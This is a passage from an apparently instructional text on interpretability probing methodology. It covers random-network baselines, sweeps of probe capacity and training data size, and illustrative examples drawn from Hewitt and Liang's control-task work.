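With 19 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. A small p-value means an untrained network would rarely match the score. The maps could still misrepresent how the trained network made its predictions.

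### Varying the evaluator's capacity

The table of controls uses one evaluator, but the differences between its rows can change with the evaluator's size, so the experimenter should repeat every row with several evaluators, from a linear one to a large network. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 12.2 points on the random ones. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably increase selectivity.

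Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a linear evaluator is 78 per cent accurate on the trained network's maps and 25 per cent accurate on the untrained network's maps, while a large evaluator reaches 82 and 61 per cent. The trained network's maps then show the class in a simple form, and the large evaluator's extra capacity mainly helps it use the input content in the untrained network's maps. If the linear evaluator had scored 30 and 25 per cent instead, the class information in the trained network's maps would be mostly nonlinear, as in the XOR example. The large evaluator's results are the same in both cases, so they can't distinguish between them.

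Varying the amount of training data is also useful. Hewitt and Liang report that Zhang and Bowman found almost no difference in part-of-speech accuracy between trained and untrained networks when the probes had plenty of data. With less data, the trained networks were significantly better.

Sometimes a probe's capacity makes little difference. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared linear probes with probes that had one hidden layer on several sequence tasks. In one setting the scores were 0.961 and 0.969, and the study's main conclusion held for both. Results like these make it less likely that the probe's computation accounts for the finding. A capacity sweep is harder to interpret if the evaluator is a pretrained language model, because even a small one may associate "superb" with praise before it is trained on any explanations.
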